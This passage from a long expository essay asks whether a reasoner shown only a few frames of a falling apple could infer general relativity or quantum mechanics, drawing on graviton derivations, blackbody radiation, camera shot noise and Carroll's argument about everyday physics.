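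The scientists start by looking for a particle that carries the force. *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (Donoghue, 2022) explains why there must be one. Newton's attraction is proportional to 1/q² when written in terms of q, the momentum that two bodies exchange. Special relativity requires a formula that all observers agree on, so a combination of momentum and energy must replace q². That combination is zero when the momentum and energy are those of a massless particle, which makes the formula infinite. Only one way of handling this infinity respects causality and keeps probabilities adding up to one, and it implies that bodies can emit and absorb such particles, which physicists call gravitons.

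The next task is to find the graviton's spin, its built-in angular momentum in units of ħ. The spin determines how strongly a moving body acts as a source of the force:

| Spin of the carrier | Source strength of a body moving at speed v | Two similar bodies | Effect on light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shrinks as √(1 − v²/c²) | attract | none |
| 1 | constant | repel | none, since light has no charge |
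| 2 | grows as 1/√(1 − v²/c²) | attract | bends it |

Spin 1 describes electricity and gives the wrong sign for gravity. Feynman chose spin 2 over spin 0 because he took the source of gravity to be energy, which grows with speed. With spin 0, as Di Mauro and colleagues point out, light would not bend at all. (Weinberg showed in the 1960s that massless particles with spins above 2 cannot carry long-range forces.)

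Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli had already worked out the equations for a free massless spin-2 particle in 1939. Nakajima shows that the simplest theory of the particle's field, h, has only four independent terms. Consistency with the conservation of energy and momentum fixes three ratios between the terms, and agreement with Newton's law fixes the one remaining number.

These equations become inconsistent once the field acts on matter, because they require the energy and momentum of their source to be conserved. An apple gains energy as it falls, so the energy of matter alone is not conserved. Deser (1970), in *Self-Interaction and Gauge Invariance*, explains that the source must also include the energy of the gravitational field itself. That adds a term to the theory, which also carries energy and so requires another term, and so on without end. Deser chose variables in which a single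 extra term completes the series, and the result is exactly Einstein's equations. Electromagnetism needs no such series, because the photon has no electric charge and so is not a source of the electromagnetic field.

Geometry appears only at the end. All matter responds to the combination

g = η + h

where η describes flat spacetime and h the gravitational field. No clock or ruler can measure η separately, so everything behaves as if spacetime were curved. The flat background becomes "a kind of unobservable ether", in the words of *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*.

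The same reasoning explains why all objects fall at the same rate, which Newton had to assume. Di Mauro and colleagues note that Weinberg proved a massless spin-2 particle makes sense in quantum theory only if it couples to all energy and momentum with equal strength.

### What the argument takes for granted

Feynman's scientists start with a great deal of knowledge. *Teaching on Venus*, a Times Higher Education review of the lectures, says they know all about "the other 30 fields of the universe". *First post-Newtonian correction to gravitational waves produced by compact binaries* (2021) says they are our equals in particle physics and have just managed to observe the planets through their clouds. From the planets' motion, they learn that all masses attract each other by an inverse-square law. By titotal's argument, they could not learn this from a few frames of a falling apple.

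A reasoner with only the apple would have to find the following premises elsewhere:

- **Quantum mechanics and special relativity.** Einstein arrived at special relativity from Maxwell's equations, which rest on experiments with magnets, wires and charged bodies.
- **A massless carrier.** A carrier with mass would give gravity a limited range. If gravity reached only a hundred kilometres and were correspondingly stronger, a single drop would look the same to within the 10 micrometres assumed above.
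- **Spin 2 instead of spin 0.** Choosing between them takes evidence that light bends or that energy itself has weight. The bending in an ordinary scene is far too small to see.
- **Restrictions on the equations.** Nakajima assumes that influences act locally and that the equations contain at most two derivatives (rates of change in space or time).

Physicists also disagree about how much the argument proves. Nakajima assumes that gravity acts equally on everything, which Deser and Weinberg derive, and a conservation identity that Einstein's equations are known to satisfy. This could make the argument look circular. Pitts (2016), in *Einstein's Equations for Spin 2 Mass 0 from Noether's Converse Hilbertian Assertion*, rejects a similar charge against the older derivations. In Pitts's account, they mainly assume that no particle has negative energy, since such particles, called ghosts, would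 probably make empty space unstable. The symmetry of general relativity then follows. Pitts quotes the slogan that "general relativity follows from special relativity by excluding ghosts" but considers it slightly exaggerated. Physicists have since revived theories in which the graviton has a small mass, which seemed untenable in the early 1970s.

Checking a theory for consistency can reveal mistakes that comparing it with good data would not. Nakajima found that the third-order term printed in Feynman's lectures doesn't satisfy the condition from which Feynman meant to derive it. The incorrect term still gives the right shift for Mercury's orbit.

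A reasoner that accepted the premises would rank general relativity above every other theory of gravity at ordinary energies, and would need the apple only as evidence that gravity exists. Without the premises, general relativity is one of many mathematical structures the reasoner could think of. Yudkowsky's actual claim, which is only that the reasoner would consider general relativity, is therefore defensible. The stronger claim that titotal attacks is defensible only for a machine that has learned a lot of physics from something other than the apple.

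### Whether Einstein's theory is as simple as Newton's

The reasoner might not need these premises if general relativity were at least as simple as Newton's law, as some of Yudkowsky's defenders suggest. Written compactly, Einstein's equations are short:

R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and T_μν describes the energy and momentum of matter. titotal answered that the symbols hide a lot and that the equations become ugly when written out. A defender replied that Newton's law hides things too, and that it looks short only to people who think flat space is too obvious to need describing.

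Both are right, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe a theory. Nakajima counts 16 candidate terms at third order, 43 at fourth and 607 at eighth if we describe gravity as a field in flat spacetime, and the series never ends. In the language of curved geometry, a single quantity, the curvature R, replaces them all. In Solomonoff induction, switching programming languages changes the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This amount stops mattering when there is plenty of relevant data. But an apple's motion provides practically no evidence either way, so the choice of language could determine whether Newton's theory or Einstein's is favored.

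Even in a language that made Einstein's theory short to state, the formula for constant acceleration would be shorter than either his theory or Newton's, and so would be preferred. Special relativity would be a reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, because it is incompatible with Newton's instantaneous force. titotal eventually conceded that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything that Einstein knew. But choosing by simplicity alone would still lead to the wrong theory. According to *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*, the simplest relativistic theory of gravity in flat spacetime uses a spin-0 field, and an observation such as the bending of light is needed to rule it out.

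### General relativity as the leading term

Decoupling makes heavy particles hard to infer from everyday observation, but it makes general relativity easier to infer. Nobody knows what gravity is like near the Planck energy. To describe it at low energies, physicists write down every term that the symmetry of general relativity allows and put them in order of the number of derivatives. In units where ħ and c equal 1, the list in Donoghue amounts to

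−Λ + R/(16πG) + c₁R² + c₂R_μνR^μν + …

The first term is the cosmological constant, which is far too small to affect an apple. The second is Einstein's theory. The later terms contain more derivatives, so they matter less at low energies. Donoghue estimates that the c₁ and c₂ terms would have a noticeable effect at one millimetre only if these coefficients were larger than about 10⁶⁵. One would normally expect them to be around 1. Burgess adds that, to a first approximation, these terms produce no force between separated bodies.

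High-energy physics can therefore change the coefficients but not the form of the leading term. *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014) describes Einstein's gravity as the unique low-energy theory of an interacting massless spin-2 particle. General relativity should emerge from any deeper theory that contains such a particle, whether that theory involves strings or something nobody has thought of yet. A reasoner can thus arrive at general relativity without knowing anything about quantum gravity, but for the same reason it could infer almost nothing about the deeper theory from general relativity.

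Quantum mechanics adds only a tiny correction at everyday distances. Donoghue gives the potential energy of two slow masses M and m as

V(r) = −(GMm/r) × [1 + 3G(M + m)/(rc²) + (41/10π) × Għ/(r²c³)]

The second term in the brackets is a relativistic correction, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for an apple at the Earth's surface. Its coefficient depends on how one defines the potential, as Burgess explains. During a short fall, the correction acts almost exactly like a slightly larger value of G, so the reasoner could not recognise it. The third term is the quantum correction, about 10⁻⁸³ for the apple. It has the same form for elementary particles and large composite bodies.

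Donoghue (2012) argues in *The effective field theory treatment of quantum gravity* that general relativity and quantum mechanics work together normally at the energies and curvatures we see around us. He therefore calls the common claim that they are incompatible outdated. The two conflict only under extreme conditions, far from those of a falling apple.

### Why such a weak force is visible

Gravity is very weak between single particles. The gravitational attraction between two protons is about 8 × 10⁻³⁷ times their electric repulsion. Much like the effect of a heavy particle, gravity's strength is suppressed by the square of a ratio of energies. For a proton, the ratio is its rest energy divided by the Planck energy, and its square is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. We still observe gravity every day, though these numbers alone might suggest that we would not.

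We notice gravity because it has a long range and always adds up. A single proton or neutron 6,400 km away, the distance to the Earth's centre, accelerates an apple by about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵¹ metres per second squared. The Earth contains about 3.6 × 10⁵¹ of them, which gives a total close to the familiar 9.8 metres per second squared. Electric forces have the same range, but positive and negative charges cancel almost exactly. If the charges of protons and electrons differed in size by even a few parts in 10¹⁸, the electric repulsion between the apple and the Earth would outweigh gravity.

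This adding-up makes the total easy to measure, but we can't tell from the total what it consists of. The apple's acceleration gives only the combination GM/R², where M is the Earth's mass and R its radius. If M were twice as large and G half as large, apples would fall in exactly the same way. Separating G from M requires measuring the pull of a known mass, as in Cavendish's method.

The weak force cannot add up like this. It is vastly stronger than gravity between two protons that are close enough together, but the W boson's mass limits the force's range to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. The weak force on a particle in an apple therefore comes only from its immediate neighbours, not from the rest of the Earth.

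## Whether ordinary light and matter reveal quantum mechanics

Decoupling suppresses the effects of heavy particles at low energies, but it does not suppress quantum mechanics, which shapes how atoms behave at the energies of the light a camera detects. For example, moving an electron in an apple's red pigment to a higher energy level takes 2 or 3 eV, so the pigment absorbs blue and green light.

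The apple's fall is different, because its action is about 10³³ times ħ. In quantum mechanics, every path that the apple might take contributes a wave, and the path's action divided by ħ determines where in its cycle that wave is. For most paths, the action differs so much from that of their neighbours that the waves cancel. They add up only around the path that Newton's laws pick out, where the action hardly changes from one path to the next. The width of this region is roughly

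spread ≈ √(ħt/m)

where t is the duration and m the mass. For an apple that falls for a third of a second, the spread is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a hundredth of the width of a proton. For an electron and a duration of 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which is about how long an electron in hydrogen would take to circle the nucleus, it is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom.

A falling apple gives no reason to prefer quantum mechanics over classical mechanics. Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined by evidence*, remarks that the two theories agree about everything in the classical domain, where the classical theory seems simpler. But Saçlıoğlu, in *The Quantum Mechanical Foundations of Philosophy*, points out that Planck's constant is small but not zero, and that a world where it was zero would look nothing like ours.

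### Warm things that do not glow

Classical physics fails most dramatically when it comes to heat. Light in a closed space can vibrate in many patterns, called modes, and the number of modes in each small range of frequency grows as the square of the frequency ν. Classical statistical mechanics gives every mode the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The total is then infinite. Saçlıoğlu complains that students rarely hear how bad this is, because it means that every object above absolute zero should continually emit an infinite amount of energy. Planck's law replaces kT with

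average energy of a mode = hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

where h is 2πħ. This is close to kT at low frequencies and practically zero once hν is much larger than kT.

The difference between the classical and quantum predictions is obvious to the naked eye. A red apple absorbs most blue-green light, and a body in thermal equilibrium emits each colour as readily as it absorbs it. By the classical formula, an apple at room temperature should shine in blue-green light about one and a half times as brightly as the surface of the Sun. By Planck's law, it is about 5 × 10³⁹ times dimmer than the classical prediction, and nobody can see an apple in a dark room. One reader of titotal's rebuttal suggested that a machine with a bee's ultraviolet vision could discover quantum theory from the classical formula's failure, but visible light is enough.

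A glowing object's colour also depends on its temperature. An ember is red, the filament of a bulb is yellow and the Sun is nearly white. In the classical formula, raising the temperature multiplies the brightness at every frequency by the same factor, so a hotter object would be brighter but have the same colour.

### Matter that does not collapse

Classical physics cannot explain why atoms have a size. An electron that circles a nucleus is constantly accelerating, and an accelerating charge radiates energy. A classical hydrogen atom that starts at its normal size would collapse in about 16 trillionths of a second. In quantum mechanics, squeezing an electron into a smaller space gives it more kinetic energy. For an electron of mass m and charge −e within a distance r of a proton, the total is roughly

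E(r) ≈ ħ²/(2mr²) − e²/(4πε₀r)

where ε₀ is the electric constant. The first term wins at short distances, so E has a minimum, at r = 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres and −13.6 eV. The atom has no lower state to fall into.

A *Book review* (2011) of Elliott Lieb and Robert Seiringer's monograph on the subject explains that bulk matter, such as an apple, also needs the exclusion principle to take up space. This principle forbids two electrons to occupy the same state. Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved in 1967 that with it, the binding energy of matter grows only in proportion to the number of particles. *The Role of the Exclusion Principle for Atoms to Stars* recounts Dyson's later result that if no charged particles obeyed the principle, the binding energy of N particles would grow as N^(7/5). Two apples placed together would then merge and become about 32% more tightly bound. Saçlıoğlu traces even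 the experience of filling a glass with water to the uncertainty and exclusion principles.

A picture of a solid apple shows none of this. When a reader argued that apples need organic chemistry and therefore quantum mechanics, titotal asked why a clump of red things would need chemistry to stick together. If matter were a continuous, hard substance, there would be nothing to collapse. Collapse is a problem only for someone who already knows that matter consists of moving opposite charges, which physicists learned from experiments with vacuum tubes and radioactive sources. *How Quantum Theory Helps us Explain* (2011) describes the explanation as starting with the theory and deriving the phenomenon, since someone who accepts quantum theory should never expect an atom to collapse. Inferring quantum theory from a stable apple requires the extra premise that matter consists of these charges.

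### Magnets

A magnet on a refrigerator door is also impossible in classical physics, given certain assumptions. Niels Bohr found this in his doctoral thesis of 1911, and Hendrika van Leeuwen found it independently in 1919. A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle but does no work on it, and in classical equilibrium the probability of a state depends only on its energy. In the mathematics, the field enters through the momentum of each particle:

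energy = sum of (p − qA)²/(2m) + potential energy

Here p is a particle's momentum, q its charge and A the vector potential, which describes the magnetic field H. To find the equilibrium state, one adds up e^(−energy/kT) over all positions and momenta. Since p runs over every possible value, shifting it by qA does not change this sum. The free energy F therefore does not depend on H, so the magnetisation, −∂F/∂H, is zero.

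*The story of magnetism* (2018) describes an apparent paradox, because Paul Langevin had already produced a successful theory of magnetism using classical statistics in 1905. According to *A rigorous proof of the Bohr-van Leeuwen theorem in the semiclassical limit* (2014), Langevin had unknowingly made a quantum assumption by giving each molecule a permanent magnetic moment. *Meissner effect, diamagnetism, and classical physics* (2011) describes the Bohr-van Leeuwen theorem as more interesting for diamagnetism, the weak repulsion that most materials show in a magnetic field, and cites the weakness of this effect as some support for it.

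The theorem applies only to systems in equilibrium. A refrigerator magnet as a whole is not in equilibrium, although the alignment of atoms within its microscopic domains is. *Boundary-induced classical Generalized Gibbs Ensemble with angular momentum* (2024) describes an exception to the theorem in which the container's shape conserves the particles' angular momentum.

Even a reasoner that saw magnets and knew the theorem might not infer quantum mechanics, because it could add tiny permanent magnets to classical physics as basic ingredients, as Langevin successfully did. A few frames of video also would not distinguish a magnet holding up a shopping list from a piece of putty.

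### The blue of the sky

The blue sky is weaker evidence for quantum mechanics than the dark apple, because classical physics explains its colour. Particles much smaller than the wavelength λ, such as air molecules, scatter light in proportion to 1/λ⁴, so air scatters blue light at 450 nanometres about 4.4 times as much as red light at 650 nanometres. Lord Rayleigh derived this from classical wave theory in the nineteenth century.

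Wallace nevertheless uses the sky as evidence, though not against classical physics. He takes quantum mechanics as established and asks whether we can use the evidence to choose between three versions of it. The first is the unmodified theory, which Wallace, following Hugh Everett, interprets as describing many branching worlds. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. In dynamical-collapse theories, the wave occasionally collapses at random. Many philosophers think that no feasible experiment could distinguish the three. Wallace answers that physicists have worked out Bohmian mechanics and collapse theories only for slow particles, not for light, so neither can yet reproduce the colour of the sky or most of the other evidence for quantum mechanics.

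Wallace considers the objection, which he credits to John Norton, that the scattering is classical anyway. He grants that the classical account is qualitatively very satisfactory but says that it treats molecules as perfectly reflecting spheres, and that calculating exactly how blue the sky is requires quantum electrodynamics, the quantum field theory of light and charges. This undersells the classical account. The formula that astronomers use, as in *Giant Planet Atmospheres and Spectra* (2009), makes no assumption about what molecules are like inside:

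σ = (8π/3) k⁴ × ((n − 1)/(2πN))²

Here σ is the effective area that each molecule presents to the light, k is 2π/λ, n is the refractive index of the gas, and N is the number of molecules per unit volume. Anyone who measures n can use classical wave theory to calculate how blue the sky is. Calculating n from the electrons in nitrogen and oxygen requires quantum theory. Like surface tension in the theory of water waves, the refractive index is a single measured number that summarizes the effects of smaller-scale physics.

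### Counting molecules

The formula can be turned around to count molecules. With n fixed by measurement, σ is proportional to 1/N², and the number of molecules overhead is proportional to N, so the brightness of the sky is proportional to 1/N. If air consisted of more numerous and smaller molecules, the sky would be darker, and if air were perfectly smooth the sky would be black. For a clear sky directly overhead, seen from sea level,

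N = k⁴(n − 1)² H I / (6π²B)

where H is the height over which the atmosphere thins out, I is the intensity of sunlight and B is the brightness of the sky per unit of solid angle.

Potenza (2015), in *The daylight sky and Avogadro's number*, measured B with an ordinary digital camera that stored eight bits per colour. In the best of his pictures, taken in February at an altitude of 2,500 metres, B was about 2.6 watts per square metre per steradian in blue light, while I was about 180 watts per square metre. With k = 1.4 × 10⁷ per metre, n − 1 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, H = 8,800 metres and a factor of 0.75 for the altitude, the formula gives

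N ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules per cubic metre at sea level

That is the accepted value, and it implies an average spacing of about 3.4 nanometres. Potenza's estimate of Avogadro's number from this picture, 5.58 × 10²³ per mole, is 7% too low. He also obtained a lower limit of 4.6 × 10²³ without a camera, using the fact that Venus is barely visible to the naked eye at noon.

Most of Potenza's other pictures gave less accurate results. Those from a town gave values up to 12 times too low, because dust brightens the sky. Small dust particles scatter exactly the same blue as air, so the two can't be told apart by colour. To calibrate the camera, he took a series of exposures and photographed the Moon. He also had to look up the refractive index of air and the height of the atmosphere, neither of which could be worked out from a few frames of a falling apple.

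Oil on water gives the size of a molecule more directly. In the eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin poured a teaspoon of oil on a pond at Clapham and watched it calm about half an acre. As Physics Today's *Organic thin films from monolayers on liquids to multilayers on solids* explains, that volume spread over 2,000 square metres is about 2 nanometres thick, roughly one molecule. Franklin never calculated the thickness, and Rayleigh published the calculation only in 1890. This example supports Yudkowsky's view, since the evidence was available for more than a century before anyone used it.

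But nineteenth-century physicists believed in molecules on classical grounds, so the existence of molecules alone is not evidence for quantum mechanics. Their size is evidence only when combined with the electron's charge and mass. In classical physics, the only length that can be formed from that charge, that mass and the speed of light is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about 19,000 times smaller than the radius of a hydrogen atom. Getting the right size requires another constant of nature, which is ħ.

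### From explaining to inferring

A phenomenon needs quantum mechanics to explain it if classical physics gives the wrong answer when applied to the phenomenon's actual constituents. But a reasoner can infer quantum mechanics only if the phenomenon is much less probable under every serious rival hypothesis, including rules that don't describe constituents. For example, the rule "apples are red, solid and dark at night" takes few bits to state and fits footage of apples perfectly.

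Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, makes a similar distinction for Planck's law. Planck could explain the measured spectrum of heat radiation in 1900 by assuming that his oscillators had only the energies 0, hν, 2hν and so on. That left open whether some milder change to classical physics would also explain it. Paul Ehrenfest in 1911 and Henri Poincaré in 1912 largely ruled out a milder change by arguing from the evidence to the quanta.

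Their most general argument uses only the fact that the total energy of heat radiation is finite. If a mode could hold any amount of energy, however small, it would hold about kT on average in equilibrium, even at the highest frequencies. Since there are ever more modes at higher frequencies, the total would be infinite. The total can be finite only if a mode has a nonzero probability of holding exactly zero energy, separate from its probability of holding a small amount. This break at zero is already a quantum discontinuity. If the spectrum is exactly Planck's, the allowed energies must be exactly Planck's too. *Science and Certainty* and the earlier *The determination of theory by evidence* (1993) treat this as a case in which observation and very weak assumptions determine a hypothesis.

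The argument needs little data. A few frames of an apple at dusk are enough, because they show a warm object that does not blaze with light, and nobody has to measure its spectrum. The argument rests almost entirely on theoretical premises: that light consists of waves with more modes at higher frequencies, that matter and light exchange energy at random, and that they reach equilibrium. Norton defends the last two. James Jeans tried to do without equilibrium and could not find a theory that fitted both the spectrum and the known behaviour of charges. Einstein showed in 1909 that radiation without random fluctuations would break the second law of thermodynamics if it interacted with a gas.

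Scholars still dispute whether the argument eliminates every classical rival. *Classical physics and early quantum theory* (1997) contests Norton's claim that the evidence settled the matter. In *Newtonian gravity, quantum discontinuity and the determination of theory by evidence*, Bonk (1997) denies that such deductions support their conclusions by eliminating rivals.

*Blackbody Radiation in Classical Physics* (Boyer, 2017) offers a specific rival to the quantum explanation. It adds random background radiation to classical electromagnetism. This radiation persists at absolute zero and has an average energy of ½ħω per mode, where ω is 2πν. Taking relativity into account, Boyer obtains Planck's spectrum without quanta, and ħ only sets the strength of the background. Ehrenfest's argument does not apply because the background has infinite energy. Only the excess over the background is finite,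 and Boyer notes that experimenters around 1900 could measure only the excess. He cites the Casimir effect, a force between uncharged metal plates that remains as the temperature approaches zero, as direct evidence for the background. The earlier *Understanding the Planck Blackbody Spectrum and Landau Diamagnetism within Classical Electromagnetism* (2016) also applies the approach to diamagnetism. Boyer's 2017 calculations cover only very small oscillators and charges that attract or repel each other electrically, which is far less than quantum mechanics explains. But someone with only everyday evidence about heat could not rule the theory out.

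Planck's step has also become an example in arguments about language models. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that more data and computing power need not lead to such steps, because Planck had "no dataset to compress". The claim about Planck is doubtful, since in Norton's account Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim had just circulated new measurements that contradicted his earlier work, and he found a formula that fitted them. The description better suits Ehrenfest and Poincaré, whose argument used almost no numbers.

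### Three colours and an unknown temperature

titotal objected to any inference from heat radiation that its spectrum depends on temperature, and the machine does not know what temperature is. For the argument from finite energy, the machine doesn't need the value. The classical total is infinite at every temperature above absolute zero, so it is enough to know that matter and light share energy at random.

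The objection is much stronger against measuring Planck's constant. The shape of the spectrum depends on h and T only through h/kT, so doubling both leaves every colour the same. To measure h, the machine would need footage of something that independently indicates the temperature, such as a thermometer whose workings it understood.

A camera also records very little of the spectrum. Each colour channel adds up all the light that passes through a broad filter:

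channel value = sum over wavelengths of (light at that wavelength × transmission of the filter)

Infinitely many spectra give the same three totals. titotal also made this point, adding that the machine would not be given the frequencies the filters pass, or even the fact that light has a frequency. One reader replied that if a bulb or the Sun lights the scene, the spectrum of a hot body is simple enough to be an obvious guess. This is reasonable, and a longer video of a cooling ember would help, because the ember's colours would follow a single curve as its temperature fell.

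But the camera would not show that the curve is exactly Planck's. An older formula by Wilhelm Wien gives each mode an average energy of hν × e^(−hν/kT), without the −1 in Planck's denominator. For orange light from a bulb at 2,700 kelvin, the two formulas differ by about one part in 7,000, too small a difference to show up in a file with eight bits, or 256 levels, per channel. The measurements that distinguished the formulas in 1900 were made at much longer wavelengths, in the infrared.

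The same reader hoped that the camera might pick up the dark or bright spectral lines of hydrogen or tungsten. Another reader replied that even a good camera will not show such lines by accident. titotal eventually conceded that someone with a spectrograph might guess that light is quantised, but thought that working out quantum mechanics itself would require more facts, such as the energy transitions of atoms or Maxwell's equations.

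### Noise that grows with brightness

The brightness of the sky reveals that air is grainy, and the noise in a photograph reveals graininess in much the same way. Most light sources emit photons at random moments, so the number that reaches a pixel during an exposure varies. If the average number is n, the variance is also n and the typical variation is √n. Physicists call this shot noise. Suppose that each photon that a pixel detects adds u to the recorded value. Then

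mean = un,  variance = u²n,  variance / mean = u

The ratio gives the size of a single step, even if the camera cannot resolve one. A flickering lamp produces noise whose variance grows as the square of the brightness, so it is easy to distinguish from noise caused by discrete steps.

An ordinary phone camera can measure shot noise. In *Quantum random number generation on a mobile phone*, Sanguinetti, Martin and colleagues (2014) lit the camera of a Nokia N9 evenly with an LED. At their chosen setting, each pixel absorbed about 410 photons per exposure, which gives a shot noise of about 20, while the electronics contributed noise equivalent to only 3.3 electrons. Each electron raised the recorded value by 1.9. Over a wide range of brightness, the variance grew in proportion to the mean, as expected for shot noise, until the pixels saturated at about 450 photons.

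A few frames are enough. *Quantum random number generation using spatial quantum noise of light* (2026) isolates the noise by subtracting one camera frame from the next, which removes everything that stays the same. With 10,000 pixels of equal brightness, a reasoner could estimate the variance to within about 1.4%. Eight bits per pixel can also be enough. If a pixel holds up to 10,000 electrons and the camera divides that range into 256 equal steps, each step is 39 electrons, which is smaller than the shot noise of 100 electrons at full brightness. This is the everyday evidence for quantum mechanics that comes closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since a few frames contain a large amount of information that nobody would notice by looking.

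However, the file has to preserve the noise. Sanguinetti and colleagues used raw data from the sensor. Ordinary video software smooths noise away and then discards small differences between neighbouring pixels that viewers do not miss. Cameras also brighten the dark parts of a picture. If the stored value is roughly the square root of the brightness, shot noise in the file no longer grows with brightness. A reasoner would have to work out this curve before it could recognise the pattern.

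Even raw data do not establish that light comes in photons, because the sensor counts electrons. If light were a smooth wave that knocked electrons loose at random, the counts would follow the same statistics, and the graininess would come from the electric charge. *A Compact Quantum Random Number Generator Based on Balanced Detection of Shot Noise* (2024) describes a device that splits the light of an LED between two detectors. Fluctuations in the lamp's current affect both detectors together, while shot noise is independent in each, so subtracting one signal from the other leaves only the shot noise. This rules out the lamp's current as the cause but not the detectors, because two detectors responding at random to a smooth wave would also be independent. Sanguinetti and colleagues cite work showing that the noise does come from the light, and mention that amplitude-squeezed light has less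 of it. No light source could reduce the noise if the detector produced it. However, this test requires squeezed light, which neither apples nor lamps emit.

### Observations that would break the tie

Better footage of the same scene would therefore leave a reasoner with a strong hint of graininess and no way to say what is grainy. Other observations are far more decisive, and most of them need a piece of equipment that separates one effect from the rest:

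| Observation | Classical expectation | What happens | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from hydrogen gas | A continuous smear as electrons spiral inwards | Sharp lines in a regular pattern | Slit and prism |
| Light on clean metal | Bright light of any colour frees electrons | Light below a certain frequency frees none | Vacuum tube and voltmeter |
| Heating a very cold solid | Each degree takes the same energy at any temperature | Each degree takes less and less energy near absolute zero | Refrigeration and a thermometer |
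| Single photons at a half-silvered mirror | Detectors on both sides sometimes respond together | Only one responds | Single-photon source and two detectors |

Norton mentions that cold solids and atomic spectra were important in persuading physicists, alongside heat radiation. The spectrum is the easiest of these to obtain. Sharp lines alone are not conclusive, since a bell also has sharp frequencies and a classical theory could give each atom a list of them. The pattern is harder to imitate. The visible lines of hydrogen follow

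1/λ = R × (1/4 − 1/n²),  n = 3, 4, 5, …

where R is about 1.097 × 10⁷ per metre. Each line is a difference between two terms, which is what one would expect if the atom has fixed energy levels and emits light when it drops from one to another. The overtones of a string are evenly spaced, whereas these lines crowd together towards a limit. The formula for the energy of hydrogen also gives the value of R from the electron's mass and charge, so the same ħ that accounts for the size of the atom accounts for the colours of its light.

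## What everyday and precise measurements say about the list of particles

Gravity and quantum mechanics apply to everything, so ordinary scenes contain traces of both. Individual particles are harder to find. The Standard Model has 17 kinds of elementary particle, and most of them do almost nothing in daily life:

| Particles | Role in daily life |
|---|---|
| Electron | Chemistry, electricity, the size of atoms |
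| Up quark, down quark, gluon | Form the protons and neutrons in nuclei |
| Photon | Light, and electric and magnetic forces |
| W boson, electron neutrino | Sunlight and some kinds of radioactivity |
| Muon | Arrives in cosmic rays, about one per square centimetre per minute |
| Strange, charm, bottom and top quarks, tau, the other two neutrinos, Z boson, Higgs boson | Almost none |

The Higgs boson is in the last row even though the Higgs field gives the electron its mass and so helps determine the size of every atom. Someone who knows the electron's mass can do all of chemistry without knowing where the mass comes from. The boson is a ripple in the Higgs field with a mass of 125 GeV. Exchanging Higgs bosons between the electron and the proton shifts hydrogen's ground state by roughly 10⁻⁶ hertz, which is far too little to measure.

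Muons are an exception, because cosmic rays supply the energy to create them. A muon that crosses a phone's image sensor can leave a short streak. This happens about once every three minutes, so a clip of three frames has roughly a one in 2,000 chance of catching one. The streak would look much like one left by an electron from a trace of radioactive material in the phone.

### Carroll's argument

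Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life. Everyday objects consist of electrons and about 254 stable kinds of nuclei, held together by electromagnetism and gravity. Carroll sets a generous upper limit on everyday energies of 10⁹ eV per particle, which includes nuclear reactions. Colliders have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle. If the world at these energies follows an effective quantum field theory, the Core Theory could fail in everyday life only if the known fields behave differently than physicists think or if there are unknown fields.

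Decoupling makes the first unlikely, but the second requires another argument, because an unknown particle could be light. Here Carroll uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory that relates different processes involving the same particles. Suppose that an unknown particle X pushes on electrons by exchanging another particle, Y, of mass M. Leaving out factors that depend on spin, the amplitudes for two related processes are

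X and an electron push on each other: g_e g_X / (q² + M²)

an electron and a positron turn into X and anti-X: g_e g_X / (M² − E²)

where g_e and g_X are the strengths with which Y interacts with electrons and with X, q is the momentum exchanged, and E is the energy of the collision. Both processes involve the same strengths and the same mass. A particle that noticeably affects the electrons in an apple must therefore also appear when electrons and positrons collide with enough energy.

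Experimenters can detect such particles even if they escape unseen. The more ways a Z boson can decay, the shorter its life and the wider the spread of its measured energy. Each kind of neutrino accounts for about 167 MeV of the total spread of 2,495 MeV. Measurements at the Large Electron-Positron Collider gave 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino, which rules out a fourth. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass interacts with known matter as strongly as neutrinos do. This measurement covers only particles into which the Z can decay, but Carroll also cites other searches. Even neutrinos are irrelevant to daily life. Carroll estimates that only about one of all those that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with the body.

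Heavier particles could drift around us unnoticed, but only in small numbers, because their total mass cannot exceed that of the dark matter. For particles of 10¹¹ eV, the limit is about three per litre. A new long-range force is also possible, but experiments show that at distances of a millimetre or more it must be at least a thousand times weaker than gravity.

Carroll lists several loopholes. Forces might depend on how particles are arranged, not just on which ones are present, quantum measurements might not be truly random, or the world might not be entirely physical. Readers of an earlier version, the blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, questioned the word "everyday" instead. One imagined a physicist drinking a beer to celebrate a new particle, an everyday event that would not have happened without the particle. Another pointed out that people only ever observe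 large-scale phenomena, so if these never depended on unknown particles, nobody could discover any. The answer to both is that a collider amplifies rare events until they change what appears on a screen, so Carroll's claim is plausible only for phenomena that nobody has built an apparatus to amplify.

A reasoner that sees only such phenomena therefore cannot discover new particles. It also could not use Carroll's argument to conclude that the list is complete, because the argument relies on collider data. The Core Theory contains more than is needed to explain everyday life. One of the blog's readers suggested that non-relativistic quantum mechanics would be enough to explain how materials behave.

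### Rules that only heavy particles break

Heavy particles are hardest to detect when they only slightly change something that happens anyway, as W exchange does to hydrogen's energy levels. They are much easier to detect when they cause something that would otherwise never happen, because even a few events may be enough.

A low-energy theory has only a few relevant and marginal terms, and these often obey rules that nobody imposed. In the Standard Model, for example, no relevant or marginal term lets a proton decay into lighter particles. Physicists call such a rule an accidental symmetry. Heavier particles can break it, because the irrelevant terms that summarise their effects need not obey it.

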